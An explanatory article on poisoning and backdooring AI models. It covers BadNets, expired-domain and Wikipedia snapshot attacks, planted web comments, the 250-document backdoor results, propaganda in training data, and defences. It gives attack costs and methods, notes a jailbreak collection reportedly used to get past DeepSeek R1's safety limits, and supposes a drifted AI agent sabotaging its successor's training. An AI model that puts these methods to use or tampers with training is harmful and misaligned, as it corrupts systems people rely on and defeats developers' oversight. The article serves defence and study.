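# Hidden tampering with AI models and their training data, and how to guard against it

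## What an attacker can alter, and why makers and users do not notice

An AI model is a program that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the name of a road sign or a question into an answer. Instead of writing its rules by hand, programmers run a training process that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers fit many examples. The weights then determine what the model does. An engineer who opens the finished file sees only numbers and cannot check them line by line as a reviewer checks ordinary code.

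Hidden tampering is an unauthorised change to a model, or to the material that goes into it, that leaves its ordinary behaviour mostly intact. One common method is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds, changes or removes training examples so that the model learns something its maker never intended. Often the aim is to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern or phrase, or meets some other condition the attacker chose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case of poisoning to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

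### From photographs to a car

Take a car with a camera that reads road signs, so that the car can slow for a speed limit and halt at a stop sign. To make the sign reader, a company collects photographs of streets, and people mark where each sign is and what kind it is. The training code then shows the model a photograph, compares the answer with the label, and computes a number called the loss, which grows with the error. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Put as a formula, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

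Σ L(F_θ(x_i), z_i),

where x_i is a photograph, z_i its label, F_θ(x_i) the model's answer and L the loss. Nothing in that sum separates an honest example from a dishonest one. If some of the photographs show stop signs with a yellow sticker and carry the label "speed limit", weights that reproduce the false label make the sum smaller, and training moves towards them.

Few companies do all of this themselves. Training a large model is expensive, so companies usually split the work into pretraining, a first large run on broad data, and fine-tuning, a smaller run that adapts the result to a task. A pretrained model that others download and adapt is called a base model. The maker of the sign reader might fine-tune somebody else's image model on American signs and sell the result to a car manufacturer, which adapts it again for Sweden. Engineers then convert the model file to run on the car's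 computer, install it, and later send out updates, perhaps trained on pictures the cars have collected.

| Stage | What is altered | Access needed | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting broad data | Web pages, public code or images that the maker will gather | None inside the company; the ability to publish or edit at a source | Staff who filter the data, if they know what to look for |
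| Labelling and fine-tuning data | Labels, model answers, user ratings | Usually an insider's or contractor's account; for ratings, a user's account | Data reviewers, the labelling firm |
| Training code and settings | The training program, outside software libraries, the source of randomness | Write access to the code or a library, or control of a hired computing service | Code reviewers, anyone who repeats the training |
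| Finished weights | The file, edited or exchanged for another | Write access to storage, the download server or the connection | Anyone who compares the file with the original |
| Adaptation by another company | The base model before download, or the new training data | A place in a model library, or access at the adapting company | The adapting company, which mostly tests its own task |
| Installation on the device | Weights, the software that runs them, the chip | Access to the factory, the device or its software | The manufacturer's engineers, hardly ever the owner |
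| Updates | The replacement file, or data collected from use | The update system, or ordinary use of the product in a planned way | The maker, on comparing versions |

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) observe in *AI Integrity*, a threat analysis of the most advanced general-purpose models, that anyone can plant text on the public internet, but they cannot control whether it survives filtering, ends up in the training run or has the desired effect. Fine-tuning data mostly comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs a foothold inside the company, but can then study the filters before choosing what to slip past them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet this data less strictly than data from the open web, though this is a judgement they have not tested with measurements.

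Some changes to the weights file are easier to notice than others. If an attacker sets weights to zero or adds random noise, the loss jumps, and developers who saved earlier copies during training can see the jump by checking their records. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains a second model elsewhere and puts it in place of the genuine one. Because the substitute performs well, developers would not notice the swap from its performance.

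An attack on the training code can leave both the data and the model's design clean. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that lowers a model's accuracy on chosen categories by manipulating only the random numbers used in training. They call defending models against tampering by suppliers a critical open problem.

### What kind of harm this is

Information security traditionally protects three properties: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), availability (a system runs when people need it) and integrity (data and systems stay authentic and free from unauthorised change). A thief who copies the sign reader's weights breaches confidentiality, but the car still stops at stop signs. An attacker who crashes the sign reader breaches availability, and the driver will probably find out. An attacker who breaches integrity leaves the product running, but some of the time it does what the attacker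 wants. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Companies lose revenue as soon as a system goes down, so they have a commercial reason to protect availability, and the think tank RAND has published a framework for protecting weights against theft. Banerjee and Aarne know of nothing comparable for integrity.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less accurate, less capable or slower. Subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker. This can be a constant bias, such as a political slant in every answer, which an evaluator can find by asking enough political questions. It can also be a backdoor, which stays inactive until a trigger appears. The most extreme form is what they call a secret loyalty, where a capable model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without any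 trigger. They rank this as the gravest long-run threat because a model that schemes may also hide its scheming.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the attacker's goal into availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. For generative models, it adds a further class, circumventing limits on misuse. It counts poisoning that degrades a model across the board as an attack on availability, whereas Banerjee and Aarne would class it as sabotage and hence as an attack on integrity. Under either label, the standard accuracy tests that any competent maker runs usually reveal general degradation but not narrow changes.

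The taxonomy divides the narrow changes into several classes. Targeted poisoning alters the answer on a few inputs picked in advance, such as the sign at one particular junction. Backdoor poisoning alters the answer on any input that carries the trigger. Model poisoning achieves the same results by changing the weights directly, and includes the case of a supplier who delivers a doctored model. The taxonomy also lists what the attacker must control, such as training data, labels, source code or the model itself. For a backdoor, the attacker normally has to intervene during training and again when the model is used. Having to put a sticker on a road sign is a real constraint, but a language model's trigger can be a typed phrase, which is easier to supply. The constraint disappears if the trigger occurs naturally in the places the attacker cares about. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant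 that inserts flaws only when it detects the comment style of American government contractors, a trigger the victims would supply themselves.

Tampering is different from misleading an untouched model. Researchers have known since the early 2010s that small, calculated changes to an image can make an honestly trained network misclassify it. They call such images adversarial examples and their use evasion. In prompt injection, the equivalent for text, someone hides instructions in a document that a language model will read. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of threats to generative AI, also lists poisoning during training separately from evasion during use.

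An evasion attack and a backdoor can look identical to a bystander, since in both cases a car may drive past a stop sign that has a sticker on it. With evasion, the attacker has to search for a pattern that the model happens to misread, and comparing the weights with the original would reveal no tampering, because the weights are unchanged. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern first, so it can be inconspicuous, and then makes the model respond to it. A cure for evasion would therefore not cure backdoors, which rely on a network's normal ability to treat inputs with a particular property in a particular way.

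### BadNets

That last argument comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the New York University paper that introduced backdoors of this kind. It covers two common ways of saving money: hiring someone else to train a model, and downloading a trained model and adapting it. In the first case, the user specifies the architecture (the number and size of the network's layers), receives a set of weights, and accepts them only if the model reaches an agreed accuracy on test images the trainer has never seen. A malicious trainer must therefore produce a model that passes this test but fails when the trigger is present. The trainer can't add a second network to detect the trigger, because the user has fixed the architecture. The attack therefore depends on whether the weights of the specified network can both classify ordinary images correctly and respond to the trigger.

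In a preliminary experiment with handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner of the image. On normal digits, the tampered networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an untampered network, which was right 99.5% of the time. When the pixel was present, the tampered networks gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time.

In the better-known experiment, Gu and colleagues used a standard object-detection network and 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three categories: stop, speed limit and warning. They tried three triggers, a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The network without a backdoor classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly. The one with the yellow-square backdoor classified 89.3% correctly, a gap too small to make a buyer suspicious. When the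 square was added to stop signs, the network classified 90.3% of them as speed limits. The figures for the bomb and the flower were 94.2% and 93.7%. Researchers call this measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour. The team then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

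A further variant shows that the errors were not simply due to the sticker getting in the way. The attacker wanted the network to give any wrong answer when the yellow square was present, and the tampered network identified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. An untampered network identified 82.0% correctly with the same sticker.

The averages make the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was. In the bomb version, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a tester who checked each category separately would have had reason to question the drop. But the tester would probably have concluded only that the supplier had delivered a mediocre sign reader.

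The researchers also tested whether the backdoor survives retraining. In this scenario, a user downloads the tampered American model and retrains it on clean photographs of Swedish signs, keeping the early layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and training the last three afresh. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model adapted from an untampered network. With the trigger on the sign, its accuracy dropped to 61.6%, against 70.2% for the untampered model. When the researchers amplified the backdoor before release, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs, but it also fell more visibly on clean signs, to 68.3%. The experiment showed that an attacker could still reduce the model's accuracy after the user had retrained it only on clean data, but not that the attacker could dictate which Swedish sign the model would report.

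These results involved small networks, one photograph of one real sign, and an attacker who fully controlled the original training. Later work has gone beyond some of these limits. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in language models persisted through fine-tuning and extra safety training, and Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

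Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained models. The most popular library at the time, the Caffe Model Zoo, offered 39 models. Many entries listed a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file that changes if any bit of the file changes, but 22 had none. One widely used model did not match its listed hash. The researchers suspected that its owner had replaced the file and forgotten to update the entry, so this was probably not an attack. But 49 users had marked the entry as a favourite, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. Downloading models has since become very common. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed one billion downloads, according to Zhang and colleagues, who point out that anyone can modify such a model afterwards with little outside oversight.

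### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

A test set consists of normal inputs, and on normal inputs a backdoored model behaves normally. How likely is a tester to hit the trigger by luck? A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the trigger is three given tokens in a row. There are

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

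possible triples, so someone who draws triples at random will hit the right one once in 1.25 × 10¹⁴ draws on average. At a million draws a second this takes about four years. Real text is not random, and some triples turn up constantly while most never do, which if anything helps the attacker, who can pick one that nobody types by accident. The sum applies to blind testing. A tester who can inspect the weights and search them for a trigger is in a better position.

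Suppose instead that the tester has run n ordinary inputs and seen no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, if a sign reader handles 30,000 stop signs without a mistake, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

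That result is useful for most engineering purposes but nearly worthless against an attacker, because the bound only holds for signs like those in the test. Suppose one stop sign in a million happens to carry a yellow sticker in the right place, and the tampered reader misreads every one of them. The backdoor then adds one failure in a million to the overall rate, a hundredth of what the tester could have detected. But an attacker can put the sticker on a sign himself, and the reader will misread that sign every time.

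Sign-recognition models make mistakes even without tampering. The untampered network in the BadNets experiment misread about one sign in ten. If a stop sign with a sticker were in the test set, misreading it would be one of many errors, and someone would have to notice that it had the sticker in common with other misread signs.

Users are even less able to notice the tampering. The driver sees a car that has read signs correctly for months. To find the cause after an accident, investigators would have to think of testing the same sign with and without the sticker, which might be gone by then.

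### Who could do it

Outsiders have no access to the maker's systems, but they can tamper with public data and with any product that learns from its users. Most documented cases are of this kind. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted in less than 24 hours in 2016; campaigns that sent millions of emails to distort Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples that people submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify real ransomware. All of these systems kept learning from new input. None of these cases was a BadNets-type backdoor, and Tay's corruption was obvious to everyone. Banerjee and Aarne report a case from 2025 that is closer to a backdoor. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories and, once the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had trained on it, could use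 it to get past the model's safety limits.

Few cases of hidden tampering are publicly documented. NIST attributes this to the difficulty of poisoning a model, which requires some control over training. That is plausible, but a backdoor that works as intended also goes unreported, so it is not possible to tell from the public record how common backdoors are.

Suppliers can alter far more. A hired trainer controls the data, code and weights until delivery, and the publisher of a base model controls everything its users inherit. The buyer of the sign reader sees only a file and a test score. A supplier may also unknowingly pass on a model that someone else tampered with earlier.

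Insiders (employees and contractors with legitimate access) can reach fine-tuning data, training code and stored weights, and they know where nobody is checking. Banerjee and Aarne highlight junior engineers, who handle training runs directly, and executives, who can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

States can combine network break-ins, recruited employees and compromised suppliers, and they can wait. Banerjee and Aarne consider them the most likely attackers, held back mainly by the diplomatic consequences of getting caught and by a limited supply of undisclosed software flaws to use against any one target. They think terrorist groups might try but would mostly have to rely on crude poisoning of public data.

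They largely dismiss ordinary criminals, arguing that tampering pays badly compared with ransomware or theft. This may be right for the large general-purpose models they study, but it does not hold for every product. The people who flooded Gmail's filter wanted their mail to get through, and criminals could profit directly from tampering with a model that approves payments or recognises faces at a door.

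The last attacker on Banerjee and Aarne's list is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence. AI companies use agents to write code, and many want them to take over AI research as well. An agent whose goals had drifted from its developers' intentions could interfere with the training of its successor. It would not need to break in, because its work already gives it access to the code.

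## Collecting training data from sources that others can change

An outsider without access to a model maker's systems has to get the maker to collect the poisoned material, usually through a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them. Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways for an outsider to be sure of getting material in.

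### Expired links and predictable snapshots

Many large image collections are lists of links. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion web addresses, each with a caption. The owner doesn't distribute the pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so everyone who wants to train on the collection has to download them, sometimes years after the owner compiled the list. By then some of the domains (the site names in the addresses) have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the owner of the list and its later users see different pictures. The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

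Between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in the ten lists the researchers examined were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of each list. For LAION-400M, which has 408 million images, that is about 40,000 pictures, far more than an attacker needs. The researchers swapped 1,000 images in their own copy of that collection and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to get a chosen picture flagged as explicit, worked more than 90% of the time.

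Old lists are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release in August 2022 an attacker could already have bought the expired domains behind 0.1% of it for less than $1,000. People also still download the old lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each, answered every request with "not found", and counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

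The researchers looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. In one collection, for which they had the original images, only one domain fitted the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. The check on LAION-400M was weaker because nobody had kept the original files, some 175 million images had changed since release for various reasons, and the researchers inspected only a sample of the affected domains.

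Wikipedia is open to a different attack, in which someone adds false text to an article just before it is copied. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment will rarely end up in a training set. But Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and instead publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. At the time of the study, it copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. False text that is on the page when it is copied stays in the copy, even if volunteers repair the live page soon afterwards.

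Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits, without editing Wikipedia themselves, to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They add that bans and limits on how fast an account can edit would prevent an attack on that scale. Most of the other languages they studied were easier targets; the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

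The researchers warned all the owners before publishing. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Six of the collections now publish a SHA-256 hash for every image. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they had logged. But three large collections released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

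### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of text for training language models. About 97% of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. An attacker owns hardly any of those pages, but many of them let strangers post comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that such a comment reaches the finished training set. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

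P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the tools that prepared Dolma 3.

| Step | Share that gets through | Left from a million crawled pages |
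|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extraction of plain text keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page counts as English | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The last three steps together let through 5.5%, so the chance from end to end is

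0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134,

or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction, but their figures for the separate stages multiply to 0.13%.

An attacker who wants n documents in the training set, and succeeds on each page with probability p, must try about n/p pages. For the 250 documents of the backdoor experiment mentioned earlier, this is

250 / 0.00134 ≈ 187,000 pages.

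At 0.15% it would be about 167,000. Graf and colleagues consider either number feasible for software that posts comments automatically.

An attacker would probably have to try more pages than this. The 3.4% counts all pages with comments, and many of those don't let strangers post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. If that share applied here, an attacker who opened no accounts would have to try about 820,000 pages. Spam filters and moderators would block more posts, but the researchers could not measure how many because, for ethical reasons, they posted only on their own test sites. On the other hand, 0.13% is an average over all kinds of pages, so an attacker who chose pages carefully would waste fewer attempts. The figures would also differ for developers whose filters are not the same as Dolma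 3's.

Rewording a planted comment helps the attacker very little. When Graf and colleagues had a language model reword comments over several rounds, using the filters' decisions as feedback, the comments did not survive filtering significantly more often. The filters score whole pages, so whether a short comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. Page-level scoring also makes the filters poor protection against planted comments, since they were designed to remove bad pages rather than single bad paragraphs.

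Advertisements failed completely as a route into the training data, although anyone can pay to appear on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that fetch the advertisements. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archive. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but inside separate frames whose text never became part of the page. The little text that did appear in the page came from the advertising networks' own software.

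Some developers have a language model rewrite crawled pages in cleaner prose before training. This removed several kinds of poison almost entirely. Garbled characters, meant to teach a model to answer with nonsense, survived in 1.2% of documents. Examples that teach a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%, and the trigger string of a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers in 6.7%. But claims that one company's products are better than a rival's survived in 65.3%, since a fluent false sentence remains false when somebody paraphrases it. (In the small models that the team trained on such claims, later fine-tuning wore away much of the effect.)

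### The DeepSeek claim

The reported poisoning of DeepSeek R1 also involves GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can post. Pliny the Liberator, the researcher behind the poisoning, keeps a collection there of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety limits, for more than 25 models. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on this collection. They reported that R1, without an internet connection, dropped its restrictions when a user mentioned Pliny's work and asked it to free itself in the same way. They concluded that it must have learned the behaviour in training.

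That is an inference from one prompt. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator did not examine DeepSeek's training data and cite no statement from the company. The confirmation they list is a social-media post by Figueroa himself. Banerjee and Aarne present the case as fact but cite only this article.

R1's training data may well have included Pliny's collection, which was public and popular. But a model can also learn who Pliny is from news stories and forum posts, and many jailbreaks work just by asking a model to play a role. The article doesn't describe sending R1 the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's, which would have been an easy control. It also doesn't describe a better but far more expensive control, which would be to train a similar model without the collection and compare the two.

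The Stack, a technology news site, reported a related episode from the same period, in which Pliny got Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce obscene song lyrics with the help of text he had placed online months before. Some observers called this poisoning, but Pliny himself said that the model's search tool had fetched the text. Vitaly Simonovich of the security firm Cato Networks classed it as indirect prompt injection, which doesn't change the model's weights. The DeepSeek case could be poisoning from public code, but so far that is only a claim by the people who say they did it.

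### Websites that may be written for crawlers

A government can publish far more text than one person with a GitHub account. The usual example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents an open multilingual model, cites investigations that found 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, apparently intended more for AI training data than for human readers. The researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this practice wrote only of a "potential intent" in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

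Whatever the intent, the pages do reach the archives. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research group at the Atlantic Council, Common Crawl held 37 English articles from the network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is only 1 in 50,000 items even when compared with a single monthly release, which has around two billion. But the articles may make up most of the material on an obscure subject.

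A page in the archive may still never reach a model. To test this, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the first sentence of known articles and checked whether it continued them word for word. It reproduced almost all of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Common Crawl had saved mostly empty pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, because its sites load their articles by script. The Pravda network remains untested by this method, because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data, which end in December 2023.

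Tests of how often chatbots repeat the network's false claims have given very different results. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots did so in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, relied on obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, and of the 416 answers they collected, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Nearly all of those references came in reply to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which there is little reliable text, rather than successful manipulation.

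Their numbers are a good reason to distrust the 33% figure. They are weaker evidence about training data, because all four chatbots were connected to search engines and could have found the Pravda pages while answering. The two explanations also overlap, because a sensible attacker would write about subjects that nobody else covers, and the result would look just like a data void.

State media can also shape a model without anyone intending to influence AI. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Hannah Waight and colleagues, found that models' answers favour governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The comparison covered 37 countries, according to Princeton SPIA (2026), but shows only a correlation, so the team also studied China in detail. They write in Good Authority that state-produced news was 41 times more common than Chinese-language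 Wikipedia in a typical training set based on Common Crawl. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) documents 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb, another collection that draws on Common Crawl. Most of this is open publishing by governments, so "tampering" is too strong a word, but it creates much the same problem for anyone collecting training data, because someone else controls the content the model is trained on.

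### What a collector can do, and what it costs

Developers first have to decide which sites to collect from. TildeOpen's developers leave out domains under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network. Such a blocklist is easy to apply, but it stops only known sites. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained readers judged 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream sites also carried those narratives. Wikipedia can pass on such material too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites. Having a language model read each page works better than a blocklist but is far from reliable. The best model tested in *SWARM* scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

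An allow-list is stricter, since the collector takes material only from named sources. The maker of a sign reader could probably work this way, since it could commission as many photographs as the BadNets experiment used. A developer of large language models would have to give up most of the web, and the loss would be greatest for languages that already have little text. Somebody also has to keep checking the list, because an approved domain can expire and be bought by someone else.

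Strangers can still post in the comment sections of approved sites. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, or at least filtering them separately. They also suggest comparing successive copies of a page and treating new comments as suspect. Removing comments is simple, but on a question-and-answer site it discards the useful text.

The next decision is when to copy. If moderators need 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the site copies its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker can no longer time the edit, and by the estimate of Carlini and colleagues this protects

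1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of articles. It protects fewer if the attacker uses many accounts to restore the edit each time. They prefer a delay. The site copies an article, waits, and applies any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime before releasing the copy. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day cuts what remains to a fifth. The data are then a day older, which hardly matters for training. Quiet articles and languages with few editors benefit least, and no delay helps against a false statement that editors take for true.

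The safest course for a collector is to keep the downloaded files. This preserves what the model learned from and lets investigators search it years later, which nobody could do properly for LAION-400M. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep auditable records of which data they used and where it came from, and such records are much more useful alongside the files. But keeping the files takes a lot of storage, several hundred terabytes for a collection like LAION-5B, and holding copies of other people's pictures raises the privacy and copyright problems that led dataset owners to publish lists of links instead.

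A collector who has only a list of links can check each download against the owner's hash and discard whatever does not match. This stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards a lot of harmless material. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a list of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched, because sites often resize and re-encode their images. Looser fingerprints can still match after such changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them. Hashes also help only if the download software checks them. Two older collections of faces included hashes, but most of the programs people used to download them ignored the hashes. A hash is only as trustworthy as the list that contains it, which is one reason to sign the list.

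None of this catches a dishonest labeller. Someone the company pays to label photographs can mark a genuine picture of a stop sign as a speed limit, and any hash the company computes afterwards will match perfectly. The usual remedy is to ask more than one person. Suppose one labeller in a hundred is dishonest, and three labellers picked at random vote on each photograph. A false label then needs at least two dishonest votes, and the chance of that is

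3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400 instead of 1 in 100. The company pays for three labels where it used to pay for one. The benefit disappears if labellers can choose their own photographs, or if one person runs many accounts.

Checking a random sample is cheaper. If someone has mislabelled 50 stop signs and the company has a second person relabel 2% of all photographs, there is about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) that the sample will include at least one of the 50. Relabelling 5% raises this to 92%. But a single wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake, so the company also has to record who set each label and, when it finds a wrong one, check that person's other labels.

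## Estimating how many poisoned examples are enough

How thorough a developer's checks must be depends on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. Researchers used to express that number as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, it gets harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is 20 tokens for every weight. By that rule, a model with 13 billion weights learns from 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, far more than most outsiders could insert.

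Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. All four sizes had runs with 20 tokens per weight, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. The team ran each combination three times. If the percentage of poisoned documents decided the outcome, 250 documents should have worked much better on the smallest model than on the largest, because their share of the smallest model's training text was more than 20 times as large.

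### 250 documents of gibberish

The backdoor in these experiments makes a model write nonsense whenever a certain made-up tag appears. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the tag and several hundred tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The harm is slight, though someone could put such a tag on a website to make models useless for reading it. The researchers chose this behaviour mainly because they could test for it right after pretraining. To test for a backdoor that inserts flaws into code, they would have had to fine-tune each model to write code first.

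They measured the nonsense by its perplexity, a standard score for how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives probability p_i to the i-th of N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent prose scores lower than random tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages, once with the tag and once without, and took the difference between the two scores. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

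With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, and without the tag the models wrote normally. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The team tested no numbers in between, so the threshold for this backdoor could be anywhere from just over 100 to 250. Charts published by the AI company Anthropic, which took part in the study, narrow the range a little. The effect set in after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the two largest models, and after 150 to 250 in the smallest. If anything, the larger models learned the backdoor from fewer examples.

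A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the share works out as

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

For the smallest model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the poisoned share of the data is 0.0035%. The traditional 0.1% is about 600 times the share needed to attack the largest model.

The poisoned documents had the same average length in every run, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the number of documents matters or the amount of text. The estimate of 187,000 pages for planted comments assumed that 250 comments would be enough, but the comments Graf and colleagues used had only about 50 tokens each. If the amount of text is what matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to try about six million pages. Anthropic notes that an attacker who is sure of getting one page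 into the data can simply make the page longer.

### Other behaviours need other numbers

Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published copies saved during training. They resumed training from the halfway point and added text that switches from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Again, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the data.

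A training program adjusts the weights after each batch, a group of examples it processes together. When many poisoned examples sat in the same batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that it has to go through a certain number of separate adjustments. In an extreme version, with batches made up entirely of poison, the attack took hold after four batches of 1,024 examples, whether the model had completed a quarter of its training or nearly all of it. That is about 4,000 poisoned examples, rather than 250. The "near-constant" in the paper's title means that the number needed stays roughly the same as the clean data grow, not that it is the same for every backdoor.

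Fine-tuning takes fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B so that it would refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

For the success rate to stay the same as n grows, the product 0.86^β · ln n has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies ln n by 5/3, so β has to rise by

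ln(5/3) / ln(1/0.86) ≈ 3.4.

With a hundred times as much data, the attacker therefore needs three or four more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so this estimate may not hold far beyond the range they tested.

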